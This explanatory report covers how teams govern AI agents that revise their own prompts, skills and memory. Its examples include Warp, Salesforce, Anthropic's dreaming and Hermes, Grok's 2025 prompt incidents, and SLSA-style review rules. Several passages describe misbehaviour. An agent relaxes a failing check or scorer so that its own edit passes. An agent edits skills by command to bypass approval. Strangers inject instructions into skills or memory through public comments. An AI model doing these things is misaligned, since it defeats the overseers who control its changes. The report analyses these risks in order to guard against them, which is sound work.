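Shorter prompts are easier to review. Decagon found that a 1,500-character limit cut prompts to a quarter of their length and reduced performance by only 0.8%. Lumer and colleagues also cite SkillOpt, a skill optimizer that makes small edits and forbids copying values from particular tasks.

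A team can also delete what looks useless and test the rest. After Lumer and colleagues removed the answer key from their prompts, the prompts kept 57% of the gain on 100 unseen tasks. That share is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for both the gain kept and the gain lost include zero. Lumer and colleagues call this version hand-written and conclude that people could get most of the benefit by writing down the rules themselves. That conclusion is less certain, because they made this version by cutting text from GEPA's winning prompt, and a person starting from nothing might not have thought of the same rules.

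### Source text or compiled output

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Programmers normally don't review or repair those instructions by hand. If something is wrong, they change the source and compile it again.

Dingler describes prompts in DSPy as a "compiled, replaceable implementation detail". On this view, the source is the task description, test tasks and scoring function that people supply. Reviewers should concentrate on these because they determine what the optimizer searches for. Corrections to them also last longer than edits to the prompt. The next run may reword or delete a warning that a lawyer adds directly to the bank's optimized prompt, but if the bank adds a test task that fails without the warning, every later winning prompt is likely to contain it.

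The argument for treating the prompt as source text is that an optimizer is a poor compiler. A compiler should preserve the meaning of the source, and usually gives the same output for the same input. Lumer and colleagues' three main runs differed only in their random seed, yet the real gains ranged from 0.079 to 0.130. An optimizer can also add rules that nobody asked for. If none of the bank's test tasks involves refunds, a generous new line about refunds won't lower the score, but the agent will follow it with customers. Because the prompt is in plain English, a reviewer can spot that line. *Self-Tuning Context* likewise describes people's ability to compare versions of the file and reject changes as an advantage.

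The second argument is stronger for a customer-facing agent while the tests have gaps. A person should check what the text lets the agent do before approving it. But Dingler's view is more useful for deciding where to make corrections. In an emergency, the bank can edit the live prompt directly, then add a test before the optimizer runs again.

The bank can also split the prompt into two parts, which the application would join. People would write the rules on refunds, privacy and when to call in a human, and the optimizer may rewrite the rest. *Self-Tuning Context* suggests a similar division, in which people set the principles and leave wording and special cases to machines. The optimized part could still contradict the fixed rules, so the bank would have to test the two together.

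### Optimizing again after a model change

When a provider retires a model, the team can rerun the optimizer on its replacement. According to GEPA's *Showcase*, Dropbox cut the time to adapt its Dash product to a new model from one or two weeks to one or two days. Since August 2025, OpenAI has offered a guide to moving prompts to GPT-5 with its own optimizer.

An old optimized prompt may still work reasonably well on a new model. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimized directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. The gap was wider on one set of math problems, where the prompt from Qwen3 8B gained only 1.1 points and the one optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini gained 5.9.

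The team should therefore test the old prompt on the new model before it starts another search. If the prompt still works well, most of the gain reported by another search may be luck, as in Hu and Tang's tests. If it doesn't, the team can run the optimizer twice, once from the old optimized prompt and once from the short original. The original leaves out workarounds for the old model's weaknesses. The new model may not need them, as Anthropic found when it cut Claude Code's system prompt.

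Both runs need the original tasks and scoring function, so a team should keep them even after it replaces the prompt. The held-out set should be new, because the old one was used to choose one run's starting prompt.

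## Warp and Salesforce: agents that revise their own skills

Warp, which makes a terminal and other tools for programmers, and Salesforce, which sells business software, run agents that keep revising skills for as long as people use them. The agents base each edit on live work, mostly on colleagues' corrections to an agent's output. A prompt optimizer, by contrast, works on tasks that a team has collected and stops when its budget runs out.

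Both accounts date from summer 2026, and neither is independent. Salesforce published its own, and *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes Warp's system on the website of Anthropic, which supplies Warp with models. However, according to the README of Warp's open-source repository, GPT models power the agents there and OpenAI is the founding sponsor. Warp's experience in that repository is therefore evidence about the method rather than about Claude.

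### Warp's two skills

Warp's first code review agent ran on a single prompt. Engineers complained about its noisy, low-quality comments. Rewriting the prompt by hand after bad reviews helped, but became impractical as more people used the agent.

Warp replaced the prompt with two skills. The base skill contains the code review instructions, and the agent loads it whenever someone opens a pull request. The improver skill is for a second agent, which runs on a schedule, compares the first agent's suggestions with people's responses, and proposes a small edit to the base skill.

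Segner reports that Warp uses this design across its open-source repository, where separate agents write specifications, review code and triage issues (sort new bug reports and requests). Hundreds of people contribute to the repository, and the agents do thousands of code reviews. Segner doesn't report how much the loops improved the agents. In Anthropic's May 2026 webinar *How Warp builds self improving agents on Claude*, Warp's chief executive Zach Lloyd said that people were still looking at figures such as the time to merge and judging progress themselves.

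In Warp's *Build a self-improving agent*, the improver for the triage agent looks for corrections from maintainers, who may change a label, reopen an issue that the agent closed, or explain in a comment why the agent was wrong. The improver should turn these corrections into general principles, because long lists of rules are hard to maintain and don't cover new situations. It may edit only a companion file with guidance for one repository, such as Warp's *triage-issue-local*. This file can't redefine the output format or the safety rules, which stay in the core skill. A bad edit could therefore cause the agent to mislabel many issues but should not change the safety rules.

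### One edit, from comment to pull request

In Anthropic's webinar, Lloyd followed one edit to the triage skill in a demonstration repository:

1. Someone reported that the app showed a raw HTTP response instead of a friendly error message. The report automatically started the triage agent, which looked for the cause, suggested a fix and assigned labels.
2. The agent left out the label "ready to spec", which means that contributors can start writing a specification.
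3. Ben, a member of Warp's team, commented on the issue that he expected the label because the design requirements were clearly defined.
4. Lloyd started the improver by hand instead of waiting for its schedule. A script that comes with the improver skill collected the recent issues with feedback, and the improver found three relevant comments from Ben.
5. The improver opened a pull request with a small edit to the triage skill and a description of the comments behind it.
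6. A person reads the edit and decides whether to merge it. After a merge, the next triage run loads the new text.

People make two decisions in this process. Ben decided the agent's output was wrong, and a reviewer decides whether the edit goes live. In this example, no evaluation gate or canary comes between the review and full use. Lloyd ended the demonstration at the open pull request, so viewers saw the proposed edit but not the merge.

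Lloyd thought the improver had drawn the right lesson, but a careful reviewer might have hesitated. Ben wanted the label because the design requirements were clear, whereas the new line applies it when an issue describes a real problem but the exact user interface is not yet defined. Ben's other comments may explain the difference. If they don't, the improver wrote a rule that fits the case but doesn't follow from Ben's reason, and the triage agent would apply it to issues that Ben might label differently. A reviewer can only find this out by reading the original comments, so it helps that the pull request describes them.

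### Scorers in place of comments

Lloyd points out in *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills* that an automatic grader can replace the human comments if the goal is clear enough. Warp has since built such graders into Warp Factories, a product that runs teams of coding agents.

In *The missing feedback loop for software factories*, Kodithala explains that these graders, or scorers, use a model to read the full record of a finished run, including the tool calls, and score it from 0 to 1. By default, Warp scores a quarter of the runs. Every few hours, another agent collects the failures, searches the records for their causes and proposes changes to the skills and settings. It has instructions to rewrite a skill as a whole and remove outdated advice, because agents tend to keep adding paragraphs at the end.

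Warp merged more than ten of these changes in a few days. One followed a run in which an agent took 275 steps, mostly screenshots and zooming, to check a one-line fix to a page's appearance. Others repaired references to skills that didn't exist where the agent was running.

Scorers supply far more feedback than human comments do, but some of it is wrong. Warp's efficiency scorer passed 96% of recent runs. Suppose it detects every inefficient run but also fails 2% of the efficient ones. About half of the 4% that fail would then be false alarms, and the improver would look for the causes of problems that didn't happen.

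Warp's *Measure and improve a factory* recommends comparing the scorer's verdicts on a few runs with a person's before relying on the scorer. It also recommends benchmarking the old and new configurations on the same tasks before adopting a change. But in Warp's diagram of the process, the improver's changes skip the benchmark and go straight to human review. These changes need the benchmark at least as much as a person's do, since the improver may have misdiagnosed the failure.

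### Salesforce's weekly loop

At Salesforce, contributors write skills for a shared repository, and reviewers kept making the same comments on them. The first pull request for a new skill took three days to merge and drew 12 comments on structure and six on conventions. Sechdeva explains in *Closing the Loop* that the company put the repeated advice into a generator, a skill that writes other skills. Contributors then merged their work in two days.

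A weekly program now keeps the generator up to date:

1. It runs only if contributors have merged at least 15 new skills and no earlier improvement is still waiting for review.
2. It collects reviewers' comments, discards replies from authors and bots, and groups similar comments. It ranks each group by frequency times severity.
3. It checks whether the generator already has a rule for each problem. An editing agent then makes at most five improvements and changes at most 100 lines.
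4. The edited generator goes through three evaluations, and any regression stops the process.
5. If the new version passes, the program opens a draft pull request for a person to review.

In the first evaluation, other agents receive 20 requests, half of which should activate the new skill, while more than 80 competing skills are also available. In the second, a script checks 21 mechanical rules, such as how to name a skill. In the third, language models grade the quality of the text against written criteria.

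The minimum of 15 skills makes it less likely that one reviewer's taste becomes a rule for everyone. The limit on edits makes each change easier to review and undo, whereas an optimizer such as GEPA can rewrite a whole prompt at once.

### What "ran out of things to fix" means

Sechdeva writes that the system "ran out of things to fix" after six cycles, and presents this as evidence that it settles down by itself. Better instructions lead to better skills, which get fewer comments, so the program has less to change. The results of each cycle support this only in part:

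| Cycle | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Found three frequent problems, all gaps in the generator's main instructions |
| 2 to 5 | Made no changes; three of these cycles stopped at the first check |
| 6 | Made minor changes to reference files only |
| 7 | Found ten patterns and made five corrections after a convention changed |

The changes did become smaller between the first and sixth cycles. But the three runs that stopped early came before the sixth, which found something to fix. The first check also counts merged skills rather than mistakes, so a slow week would stop the program even if every new skill had serious faults. Sechdeva doesn't explain why the remaining cycle made no changes.

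Salesforce measures success by whether a repeated comment disappears, such as from five pull requests in one period to none in the next. Some comments will disappear by chance. If a problem affects five of 34 new skills, a later period with only 15 skills has about a 9% chance of containing no cases, even if the generator hasn't improved. The program also picks the most frequent comments, some of which were unusually frequent that week and would probably become less common anyway. Reviewers may also stop commenting, and Sechdeva acknowledges that the method fails when they approve work without reading it.

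The seventh cycle is better evidence that the loop is useful. Salesforce had changed which fields a skill file may contain, and the generator was still using old ones. Reviewers objected in five pull requests. The program connected their comments, traced them to the generator, and corrected it without anyone asking it to. Sechdeva writes that "no one noticed the drift", but those reviewers had noticed its effects.

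It made five of the ten possible corrections, the most the limit allows, so at least some of the other five may have had to wait for the next cycle. A limit that suits routine refinements can delay repairs after a large change in conventions.

### Edits that take effect without a release

Warp and Salesforce both turn an agent's edit into a pull request. In other systems, an agent's notes or skills can change its behavior with no release step.

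Anthropic's managed agents write notes as they work and keep them in memory stores, which are files they can read in later sessions. Over time the notes accumulate duplicates and contradictions, so Anthropic added a feature called dreaming in May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream takes one memory store and the records of up to 100 past sessions. It produces a second store, with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added.

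A dream never changes the original store. It produces a new one that takes effect only when attached to future sessions, so a developer can read it first and discard it if it's bad. The record of the dream also remains available. A dream therefore resembles a release, with the old store as the rollback target. But review is optional, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that users can let dreams update an agent's memory automatically, and a program can attach the new store as soon as the dream ends. The agent's everyday notes don't go through this step. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* mentions audit logs for these notes, as well as permissions that can make a store read-only for some agents.

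Segner distinguishes skills, which people change deliberately, from memory, which an agent rewrites all the time. The distinction is less clear in practice because memory can also hold advice on how to do a task, much like a skill. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents at Harvey, a legal AI company, used dreaming to remember workarounds for file types and tools. A team that reviews every skill but no memory would miss such changes.

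Harvey's completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the agents must have started out completing about 17% of these tasks at most. An agent that already completes most of its tasks has much less room to improve.

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, can directly create, change and delete its skills after it solves a hard problem or a user corrects it. Nous Research's *Skills System* states that it does this freely by default, including during a background review after a conversation. An automatic check warns about skills that are too long or read like incident logs, but it never blocks a change. Separately, the Curator archives skills that the agent no longer uses, according to CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*.

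Users can turn on an approval setting that makes Hermes hold each change until they have seen the difference between the old and new text and approved it. They can also have Hermes save new skills in a Git repository, but a person or program still has to commit each edit to create a history. Existing skills stay in their old folders.

| System | Record of earlier versions | What a person can review | When an edit takes effect |
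|---|---|---|---|
| Warp and Salesforce | Git history | The pull request | After the merge |
| Anthropic's everyday memory | Audit logs | The notes, after the agent has written them | When the agent next reads them |
| Anthropic's dreams | The original store | The whole new store | When a person or program attaches it |
| Hermes, default setting | Git, if the user sets it up | The skill, after the change | When the agent next loads it |
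| Hermes with approval | Git, if the user sets it up | The exact change, in advance | After approval |

A dream is harder to review than an edit to a skill. It may reorganize a whole store, so a comparison with the old version can show changes almost everywhere. Developers can specify content that the dream should leave unchanged, and a program can then check that those parts are the same.

### When a failed task teaches nothing

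These systems assume that an agent can work out from its experience what to do differently. Yusen Hu's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), tested this with agents that could carry lessons from one task to the next but couldn't retry a task, much as a support agent can't serve the same customer again from the start.

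The experiments build on Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a method in which an agent collects its lessons in a written playbook. Hu asked whether the optimizer that writes the playbook would also improve if it could remember its earlier work. One version started without experience, and another first practiced offline, where it could retry tasks.

On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps, neither version reliably did better than the corresponding ACE agent without this memory. In a test with a smaller model, the optimizer with memory wrote a much larger playbook and the agent did worse. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that unchecked growth hurts performance, which fits Warp's advice to keep skills small.

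AppWorld's tasks are related and reuse the same apps, so lessons from one task often help with another. Hu then tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tasks, and found no consistent gain over agents that didn't learn.

To look for reasons, Hu built an automated process that audited 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed, using the benchmark's internal files and records of the agents' runs. The audit found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, and evidence that the agent also made mistakes in 35 of them. In the other 39, it found no well-supported mistake for the agent to learn from. An agent that rewrites its instructions after every failure could therefore adapt to faulty tests. Hu chose tasks with many failures, so these figures don't show how common faults are in Toolathlon as a whole.

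The results apply more directly to Warp's scorers than to its human comments. A low score shows that a run went badly but not whether the skill, the environment or the scorer was at fault. Some of Warp's failures came from missing skills, which rewording the instructions would not have fixed. A maintainer's explanation of what the agent should have done identifies the cause. Warp and Salesforce also each work on the same repositories every week, so their agents probably have more reusable lessons than agents on Toolathlon.

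### How corrections from live work can mislead

An optimizer compares candidates on a fixed set of tasks. When an agent learns from live work, its earlier edits affect what it sees next, and people correct only the mistakes they notice.

This can push an agent in one direction. Engineers notice a useless review comment immediately, but they may never notice a bug that the agent failed to mention. Suppose they report half of the useless comments and only a tenth of the missed bugs. An improver sees mostly complaints about noise and tells the agent to comment less:

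| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Useless comments | 20 | 10 |
| Missed bugs | 20 | 30 |
| Total mistakes | 40 | 40 |
| Corrections from engineers | 12 | 8 |

Corrections have fallen by a third, although the agent makes as many mistakes as before and the new ones are probably worse. A team that judges progress by the number of corrections would conclude that the edit worked.

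Salesforce's second loop, which improves its automatic code reviewer, guards against part of this. It uses both people's responses to the bot's suggestions, which they accepted or disputed, and problems that people found but the bot missed. Warp could add a similar check by planting known bugs in test pull requests, so that its count of missed bugs would not depend on an engineer noticing them.

An earlier edit can also produce evidence that seems to support it. Anthropic designed dreaming to find workflows that several agents have converged on. If a wrong note leads all the agents that share a memory store to skip a check, their records will consistently show it skipped, and the next dream may treat this as an established practice. Comparing them with agents kept on an older store without the note would show whether skipping the check helps.

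Live work can also include text from strangers, such as comments on issues in a public repository or customers' messages to a bank's support agent. Someone could try to use that text to insert an instruction into a skill or a memory store. Segner recommends deciding whose feedback counts, having the agent check feedback before accepting it, and keeping a person involved in either the filtering or the final review. For a public repository, deciding whose feedback counts is a security measure as well as a way to improve quality.

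### Keeping the agent away from its gate

An optimizer normally can't change its own scoring function, but an agent that revises its own skills may have write access to the repository that holds its tests, or to the prompt registry. With either, it can release a bad edit without fixing it. It could do this without intending to cheat. For example, an agent told to resolve a failed check might decide that the check is outdated and relax it.

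The agent must therefore be unable to alter anything that decides whether its edit goes live. That includes the test tasks, the judge's instructions, the pass threshold, the permission to merge and the "production" label. The systems meet this requirement to different degrees:

| System | Gate | Is the gate out of the agent's reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Warp's improver skills | A person merges the pull request | Yes, if the repository allows only people to merge |
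| Warp Factories | A person merges the pull request | The merge can be, but agents may propose changes to the scorers |
| Salesforce's generator | Three evaluations, then a person | The final approval is, but the evaluations may not be |
| Anthropic's dreams | A review before someone attaches the new store, if the team wants one | Yes, if the agent can't attach stores itself |
| Anthropic's everyday memory | None, unless the store is read-only | There is usually no gate |
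| Hermes, default setting | None | There is no gate |
| Hermes with approval | The user approves each change | Only if file permissions prevent direct edits |

Warp's basic improver skill includes an instruction not to push directly to the main branch. An agent may not follow that instruction, so the repository's permissions also have to enforce the restriction. If a team wants only people to merge changes, Warp tells them to enforce this through branch protection, a repository setting that blocks unapproved changes.

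In Warp Factories, scorers and skills are in the same set of files, and agents can propose changes to any of them. One pull request could therefore change a skill and relax the scorer that evaluates it, which is the same problem as with the insurer's gate for Claude Code. Requiring a separate approval for changes to scorer files would work here too, or Warp could keep those files in a repository that the improver can read but not change.

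Salesforce requires a person to approve edits to its main skills. Changes to evaluation datasets and bot settings can merge without that approval if they pass the automatic checks and the bot's review and someone has resolved the comments. Salesforce thinks these changes can do little damage. But if the datasets and settings include the 20 test requests or the reviewer bot's own instructions, changing them affects what the gate can catch. A human reviewer might then rely on a good evaluation result without knowing that the test had become easier. Sechdeva doesn't specify whether they are included, or whether the editing agent can propose such changes.

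The approval setting in Hermes covers changes that the agent makes with its skill-editing tool. But skills are ordinary files and Hermes can run commands, so an agent with permission to write to the skills folder could probably use a command to edit a skill without approval, or change the setting itself. Nous Research recommends file permissions for shared skills that must stay read-only, and these would block such edits.

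According to Warp's *How to build a cloud software factory*, its code review agent can only read pull requests. The agent writes its comments to a file, and a separate script posts them. An improver could work the same way, writing a proposed edit to a file for a script to submit as a pull request. The improver would then need no permission to write to the repository, and a mistaken or manipulated run could at worst propose a bad edit.

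Salesforce wants its reviewer bot to replace the human reviewer for skills once the bot is reliable enough. The bot would then approve or reject the generator's edits, while its own instructions keep changing through a similar loop. Both loops would also lose much of the human feedback they depend on. Contributors could still dispute the bot's comments, but no reviewer would regularly point out what the bot had missed. Salesforce could keep measuring those misses by having people review a random sample of the skills the bot approves.

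## Grok in 2025: prompt edits and the controls that depend on a human author

Companies designed several controls for human authors, including the human review that Salesforce hopes to hand over to a bot. These controls can fail with human authors too, if one person can bypass them. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, had such a failure in May 2025 and a different one in July. Grok replies publicly to people who tag it on the social network X, so anyone can see the effects of a bad prompt.

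### The edit of May 14

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours that day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa.

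xAI published its statement late on Thursday. It called the edit unauthorized and said that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees can't change the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The statement doesn't include the text of the edit, the name of the person who made it, or an explanation of how it got past review. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes the edit to an employee. Grok's answers to users also attributed it to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no information about who edited its prompt unless someone provides it, so those answers aren't evidence.

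In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, according to a post by xAI's Igor Babuschkin that Willison quotes. xAI reverted the edit once people pointed it out, and Babuschkin told users that "the system is working as it should", as Fortune (2025) reports. Users detected the edit quickly, but they could object only after it was live, and this didn't stop someone from making another unreviewed edit in May.

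### The update of July 7

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). By July 8, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". It also accused a woman in a video of celebrating children's deaths in recent Texas floods, and tagged an X account that appears unconnected to her. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what seems to be the same video in a post from 2021.

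xAI traced the posts to a different change. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said that an update to code upstream of the bot had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update added a set of outdated instructions to the text that the model received. xAI ran ablations, the method that Anthropic later used on Claude Code's prompt, and blamed three of the added lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. In a hostile thread, Grok therefore joined in.

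The old instructions were live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., more than three hours later.

Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Willison at first suspected the new lines in the published prompt, and The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI later reversed its prompt changes. Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objected that a small prompt edit couldn't push other companies' models into such behavior. If Bicking is right, the prompt only triggered the behavior. xAI's ablations can show which lines set it off, but not why the model was so easy to influence.

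The bot's posts still had effects after it was switched off. Within days, users of xAI's newest model, Grok 4, found that asking the model for its surname could make it search the web and find the "MechaHitler" posts and memes. xAI added an instruction telling Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

The two incidents allow a partial check of what xAI promised in May:

| Promise | What outsiders could verify |
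|---|---|
| Publish Grok's prompts | xAI created the repository and updated it, but it never contained the lines that xAI blamed in July |
| Stop employees from changing the prompt without review | Nothing, because xAI didn't describe the new checks |
| Monitor answers around the clock | By its own account, xAI noticed a fault that went live at 11 p.m. only the next morning |

Willison found the gap in the first row by searching the repository's history. He noted that xAI copied its prompts there by hand and suggested that each deployment should update the repository automatically. Automatic updates might still have missed the July fault if they copied only the prompt file, because other code added the instructions later. A more reliable check would compare the full text the model receives, apart from users' posts, with the approved version. A program could do this on every request by comparing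 hashes.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that xAI was still regularly releasing prompts for several Grok products. In April 2026, however, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Either xAI had stopped by then, or Willison didn't consider it a major lab or didn't consider its repository adequate. X investigated new racist posts by Grok in March 2026, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

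### What code review needs from an author

Code review is meant to find mistakes before release and ensure that a second person understands the change. It works for human authors partly because they write slowly enough for colleagues to keep up. A careful review of one prompt edit might take 15 minutes, including time to read the conversations that led to it. If an agent made 20 edits a day, reviewing them would take five hours, and the reviewer would probably start to skim.

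Reviewers also rely on the author's intent, and they can ask a colleague why he or she deleted a line. An agent will answer too, but it composes its explanation when asked, and that explanation may not be the actual reason for the edit. The request a person gave the agent is better evidence. Suppose the bank's engineer asked for shorter replies about late cards, and the agent also deleted the rule for calling in a human. A reviewer who compares the request with the edit will see that nobody asked for the deletion.

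Commit messages are meant to record the intent behind a change, so an agent's message should include the original request. If no person made a request, as when an agent revises its own skills, there is no human intent to record until someone approves the edit.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security requirements for producing software. From its second level up, SLSA's *Source* requires the system that stores the code to record who moved a branch to a new version, and when. *Source* treats this history as evidence that the organization intended the change, whatever the author was thinking. That works for an agent's edits too, provided that the agent can't move the branch by itself.

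Reviewers must also see what a change will do, and SLSA requires a clear representation of the result. xAI hasn't published its July code change, but if an engineer reconnected an old code path, the reviewer may not have seen any of the prompt text. For an agent configuration, the useful representation is the complete text the model receives before and after the change. A program can generate both versions for every pull request.

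Even a careful reviewer can miss faults, as happened with Claude Code's caching bug, so review can't be the only check for either kind of author.

### Who counts as the second person

A two-person rule prevents anyone from making a change alone, whether out of malice, haste or misunderstanding. It works only if the second person is independent enough to refuse.

SLSA's highest level for source code, Level 4, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so a change submitted by an agent needs two human reviewers instead of one.

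SLSA lets an organization allow a "trusted robot" to merge changes without two reviews. One example is Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's outside packages. To qualify, a robot must have an identity and code that no one can influence unilaterally. An agent's prompt should count as code, since it determines what the agent does, and a single engineer can often edit it, so few coding agents qualify. An agent that can rewrite its own skills doesn't qualify either. An earlier SLSA draft defined a trusted robot as automation that could "propose and/or approve changes", but the current definition no longer mentions approval.

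The stricter requirement for agents can be bypassed if an agent submits its work through an engineer's account, because the repository then records a human author and one colleague's approval seems to be enough. Teams can prevent this by giving each agent its own account and denying it access to anyone else's.

GitHub's guide to its coding agent, *Review output from Copilot*, states that if a repository requires approvals, "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number". An earlier version specifies that this applies to the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. GitHub thus treats the requester much like an author, who can't approve their own work either. Someone else has to approve the change, but GitHub doesn't require the requester to have read it.

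Since September 2026, the separate reviewer of a change can be another program. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview feature that lets Copilot's automatic reviewer give one of the required approvals. The feature is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new commit cancels the approval. The announcement doesn't mention an exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote, so a team should test whether Copilot can approve its own work before turning the feature on.

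Code owners are the people or teams a repository lists as responsible for particular files. Their approval is meant to ensure that a change has the agreement of someone who knows those files and will have to deal with the consequences. An agent may know a file as well as any person, but it can't be accountable for the result because it has no job, budget or reputation to lose. At the bank, the compliance team could own the rules on refunds, while Copilot approves changes to how the agent searches help articles.

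Ownership by file can miss changes to a prompt that are made in other code. In the July incident, the update that changed what Grok read was in code upstream of the bot, so a rule requiring an owner's approval only for prompt files wouldn't have applied to it. A team can close this gap by also requiring the prompt's owners to approve any change that alters the assembled text.

### Signatures and separate duties

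A signed commit carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The code shows which key signed the content and that nobody has altered it since. The control relies on identity, so it works as well for an agent with its own key as for a person. If the agent uses an engineer's key, the signature shows only that one of them made the commit.

A person remains the same author from day to day, but an agent can behave differently when its model or prompt changes. The agent's signed commits, notes and skill versions should therefore all include the release number of its configuration.

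A signature doesn't show that anyone read the change, or that its author had permission. If the person who edited Grok's prompt in May had a valid key, they could have signed the edit. The signature might have helped xAI identify them, but only a rule that blocks unapproved changes could have stopped the edit.

Financial auditors look for a related control, separation of duties. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. Auditors usually check whether the person who writes a change to a financial system can also put it into production. If one person can't do both, fraud requires at least two people, and someone else has a chance to catch an honest mistake. An agent that issues refunds may fall under such an audit because its prompt affects payments recorded in the accounts.

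Using separate accounts for writing and deploying doesn't separate the duties if the same engineer controls both. To check, the bank can list everyone who can use each account's key, edit its instructions or change its permissions. Anyone who appears on the list for both accounts can write and release a change alone. A protected label in a prompt registry separates the duties only if neither the agent nor its owner has permission to move it.

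An agent doesn't profit from a fraudulent refund, which removes one reason for the control, but someone who manipulates the agent may profit. If a customer's message tricks the agent into proposing a more generous refund rule, a separate agent that deploys the change could be tricked too if it reads the same message.

### The author on call

Some teams ask the author of a change to stay available after its release, because the author usually knows the most about it and can fix it fastest. Authors who expect to be woken at night if a change fails also have a reason to test it properly.

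An agent is available at any hour and could revert a change within seconds. It is less certain to know about the change, because a new session has access only to what the team stored from the earlier one. The prospect of being woken at night also can't make an agent more careful, because it is no hardship for the agent.

The bank can let the agent monitor the metrics and restore the baseline, but the agent may overlook harm it didn't foresee, so a person on call has to be able to recognize harm and switch the agent off. The July incident suggests that having someone on call isn't enough. xAI had promised a round-the-clock team two months earlier, so either Grok wrote few bad replies overnight, the team missed them, or nobody on duty acted.

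A strict two-person rule can also slow down a repair at night. SLSA applies its rule to all changes in a protected branch, including a commit that restores an older prompt. A team with one person on call can have two people approve the baseline and the rollback procedure in advance, then let the person on call switch to the baseline through a registry label.

### Two accounts, one engineer

Suppose an engineer at the bank asks an agent to reduce complaints about late cards. The agent adds a line to the prompt to offer these customers a refund of the delivery fee. A second agent, running on the same model under another account, approves the edit. The engineer created both accounts, holds both keys and wrote both agents' instructions.

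The repository shows an author and a different approver, which looks like a normal review. The number of independent judgments depends on what the bank wants protection from:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many accounts agreed to the change? | 2 |
| How many people read it? | 0 |
| How many people would have to cooperate to release a deliberately harmful change? | 1 |
| How many independent judgments protect against an honest mistake? | Between 1 and 2 |

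The last answer depends on how often the two copies make the same mistake. Suppose 50 of the agent's 1,000 edits are faulty. An independent reviewer catches 80% of the faults and misses ten. But 30 of the 50 faults come from misunderstandings that the two copies share, such as a wrong idea of when the bank gives refunds. The second copy catches only 10% of those 30 and 80% of the other 20, so it misses 27 and 4, or 31 in total.

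| Reviewers | Faulty edits that get through, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| One copy of the author's model | 31 |
| Two copies | About 28 |
| One independent reviewer | 10 |
| Two independent reviewers | 2 |

An independent reviewer misses 20% of the faults, and the copy misses 62%. Since 0.2^0.3 ≈ 0.62, the copy's approval is worth about 0.3 of an independent review. If the author's own judgment counts as one, the change has had about 1.3 independent judgments. A second reviewing copy hardly helps, because it misses the same 27 shared faults. These percentages are invented, but the bank can measure its own by collecting the agent's faulty edits that people caught and checking how many a fresh copy would have approved.

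A reviewer running on another company's model would probably share fewer misunderstandings, but the third row of the first table would stay the same because the engineer could still tell the reviewer to approve everything. Preventing that requires someone else to control the reviewing account.

The rules of SLSA and GitHub lead to different results here. The next table assumes that the agent submits the change through its own account, that the bank has made no exception for trusted robots, and that GitHub requires one approval:

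| Who approves the agent's change | SLSA Level 4 | GitHub, if the agent is Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model | Not enough | Not enough by default |
| The engineer who asked for it | Not enough | Not enough |
| A colleague | Not enough | Enough |
| The engineer and a colleague | Enough | Enough |

GitHub's rule works because GitHub can identify who gave Copilot the task. If the engineer instead runs another agent through an ordinary account, GitHub probably can't link that account to the engineer, so the engineer's approval would count. The bank would then need its own record of who controls each agent.

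### A responsible person for every change

One response to these problems is to make a named person accountable for each change that an agent writes, which also gives everyone else someone to ask about it. *AURA* does this for the code changes that its models propose.

According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, news outlets reported a stricter rule at Amazon in March 2026, after outages of its retail site, one of which lasted six hours. Citing the Financial Times, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

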